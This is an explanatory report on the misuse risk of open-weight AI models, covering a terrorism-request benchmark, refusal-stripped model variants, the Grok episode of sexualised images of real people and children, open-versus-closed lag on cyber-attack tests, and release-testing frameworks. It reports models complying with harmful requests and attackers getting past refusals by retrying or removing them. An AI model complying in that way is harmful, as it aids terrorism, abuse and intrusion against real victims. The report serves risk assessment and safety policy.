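Records of AI misuse probably understate the misuse of downloaded models. A provider may find a criminal's conversations in its logs and report them, but it has no logs from a private copy. Investigators may learn about misuse of that copy only if they seize the computer. If most recorded cases involved hosted services, that would therefore be weak evidence that criminals prefer hosted services.

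### A benchmark of terrorism-related requests

Tech Against Terrorism has also tested how models respond to requests for help with terrorism. In July 2026 it published the results of a pilot based on nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models, of which four were closed and 23 had open weights. Third parties had modified two of the open models to remove their refusals.

The organisation listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them. Each test was a single written request with no follow-up and no jailbreak. The requests had three versions: the user stated a harmful purpose, gave no purpose, or claimed to be doing research. To judge whether a reply was useful, the testers compared it with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar time.

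About a third of the replies gave real help beyond what those searches would return. The models refused outright in 57 per cent of cases. In another 15 per cent, they began with a refusal or warning but then gave the full answer. An automatic scorer that checked only the opening words might have counted 72 per cent of replies as refusals.

The two versions modified to remove refusals complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Across the sample, models complied 17 per cent of the time when users stated a harmful purpose and 42 per cent when they claimed to be researchers. If these averages include the two modified models, and every model received the same number of requests, the other 25 complied about 11 and 38 per cent of the time, respectively.

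The gap between 38 per cent and 89 or 100 per cent suggests that removing refusals raises compliance well beyond what a simple change of wording achieves. But it is a poor estimate of the added risk for any particular model, because the 25 models were not the same as the two modified ones and the testers tried no demonstrations or other strong prompts. The compliance rates also don't measure whether the answers were correct.

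Open models were not always less safe than closed ones when their safeguards were intact. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open Falcon3, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the open MiniMax close behind. The pilot included only four closed models, too few to establish how closed and open models compare in general. It does show that some developers have trained open models to refuse at least as well as leading closed ones, though anyone with the weights can still try to undo that training.

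Models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and running autonomous operations. Removing refusals changes little where a model already complies, so it may add more risk for explosives than for planning, even if the planning help is more useful to an attacker.

### When a hosted service needed only prompts

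Serious misuse doesn't require access to a model's weights. In early 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot hosted by X's owner xAI, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. Grok often did so, including with photographs of children. Users needed only a photograph and a short request, and many posted the results publicly.

The company could change the service for everyone at once. It first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which tied requests to a payment record. It then announced that it had blocked all users, including subscribers, from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing. Journalists who tested Grok afterwards still obtained some sexualised images, and the company could not recall the images that users had already shared.

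Before these changes, access to an image model's weights added less to this kind of misuse, because Grok's users could already make such images with a prompt. Once a host blocks a harmful use, the difference between its service and a downloaded model grows, so the risk added by open weights can change even when the open model stays the same.

The case also weakens any argument that hosting is itself a safeguard. A host has to choose to restrict its service, and xAI acted only after users had made many harmful images.

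### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Someone who gets past a closed model's safeguards may gain more than someone who modifies an open model, because the best closed models are more capable. The size of that advantage depends on how quickly open models catch up.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag from January to late May 2026 at four months. Its index combines results from many tests into one score, and the gap on that index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap between any two models is less certain. Moonshot AI's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index in April, with a plausible range of 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5.5 came out three days later and scored 158.2, with a range of 155.4 to 165.8.

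The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models* reports that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't train on. Part of that difference may arise because testers hire other companies to run the open models, and some of them run the models badly. In December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

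AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity, where the gap bears more directly on misuse. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks that require specific skills. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

AISI also tested whether models could carry out a long attack by themselves in a simulated company network of about 20 machines with no active defenders. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore longer than AISI's headline figure of four to seven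 months. AISI treats the results of this test as weaker evidence than those of the short tasks because it used fewer simulations.

AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The gap may not keep narrowing, because the newer comparison was made before any open model had matched the large gains of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading American models. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, while the most capable American model reached step 28.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar overall estimate, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

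Whether a lag of several months behind closed models outweighs the advantage of modifying the weights depends on the task. Suppose a modified open model complies with 95 per cent of requests and succeeds at half the tasks it attempts, so that it completes 47.5 per cent overall. To match that, a closed model that succeeds at 60 per cent of the tasks it attempts would have to comply, and get its answers past the filters, 79 per cent of the time, which few attackers could expect from a well-protected service.

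For a task near the limit of what current models can do, an attacker may prefer a closed model, even if most attempts fail and the provider might notice them. If the open model succeeds 2 per cent of the time and the closed one 40 per cent, the closed model does better once more than about 5 per cent of requests get through.

That advantage lasts only until an open model catches up. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Four months may be enough to fix a widely used program, but many organisations take longer to install the fix.

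The safeguards on recent open models would have done little to slow an attacker. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's short tasks but answered after a few more attempts. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber work without refusing. For these models and this kind of request, removing refusals would give an attacker almost nothing that prompting doesn't already provide. Escaping a host's monitoring and filters would help the attacker more.

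### What developers should test before release

Researchers disagree more about which comparison should decide a particular release than about whether to publish weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue for judging releases by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond that from closed models and web searches. They found that most misuse studies at the time had not made this comparison and so could not show how much risk open models added.

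"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposes steps for assessing a threat. The assessor first describes the threat, then the risk and the defences that exist without open models. Next, the assessor gives evidence of how much risk an open model would add and how easily society could defend against it, and states any assumptions. Showing that a model can write convincing scam emails would not be enough. The tester would also have to show that, despite spam filters and other defences, the model makes scams more successful or more common than other available tools do.

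Kapoor and colleagues weigh this risk against wider control over how models behave, more innovation, faster research, greater transparency and a market less concentrated in a few companies. These benefits can be hard to measure too, and a developer could use the lack of evidence on either side to justify the decision it already prefers.

Bengio and colleagues accept marginal risk as one approach but put more weight on testing before release. They write that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers should evaluate the risks before publishing weights, using the established tests for closed models and additional tests that account for tampering. They also describe giving outside auditors full access and releasing a model to progressively larger groups, which gives developers a chance to find problems while they can still withdraw it.

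The benefits of open weights that Bengio and colleagues describe go mainly to people who could not build such a model themselves. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but a smaller organisation can adapt an open one to a minority language or to medical notes and keep sensitive data on its own machines. Bengio and colleagues say these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

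Tse and colleagues cite that judgement in their November 2026 framework but leave out the condition about dangerous capability. The omission matters because the framework covers the most capable open models, which may not meet that condition. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, publishes such models.

The framework's tests are nevertheless the most demanding of the three. Tse and colleagues want developers to simulate steering, pruning, quantization and other changes, as well as worst-case fine-tuning, and to compare the results with existing tools and closed models. They want developers to test again after any important change to the training, the model's tools or the release method. They also want lower danger thresholds for open models than for hosted ones, because no host can limit who uses an open model.

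The results place a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, a developer can publish the weights if the risk is acceptable even after someone has stripped the safeguards or trained the model for harm. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages, and in the red zone, the developer should suspend the release. The decision also depends on how well society could withstand the harm, so better defences could make the same model safer to publish later.

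Under the framework, the amount of testing depends on how a model compares with the closed frontier. A model that exceeds it needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit, one at the same level needs standard tests, and one well below it needs only simplified tests. The leading open models lag the frontier by about four months, and the framework doesn't define "well below" in months or points, so developers could reasonably disagree about which of the two lower tiers applies to them.

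Tse and colleagues list many of the same benefits as the other two groups but give more attention to security. Defenders can run an open model on their own systems to look for vulnerabilities, and red teams can attack it with the tools a real adversary would use. Safety researchers also need weights for much of their work, including the experiments on refusal directions and steering, which an ordinary hosted interface would not have allowed.

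Marginal risk is hardest to apply to a series of releases. If each of ten models raises the risk by 5 per cent over the one before, each may look acceptable when compared only with its predecessor, but together they raise it by 63 per cent. Wallace and colleagues, Bengio and colleagues, and Tse and colleagues all raise this concern. Comparing each new model with a fixed starting point would reveal the cumulative increase, but developers would first have to agree on the starting point and on how much total risk is acceptable.
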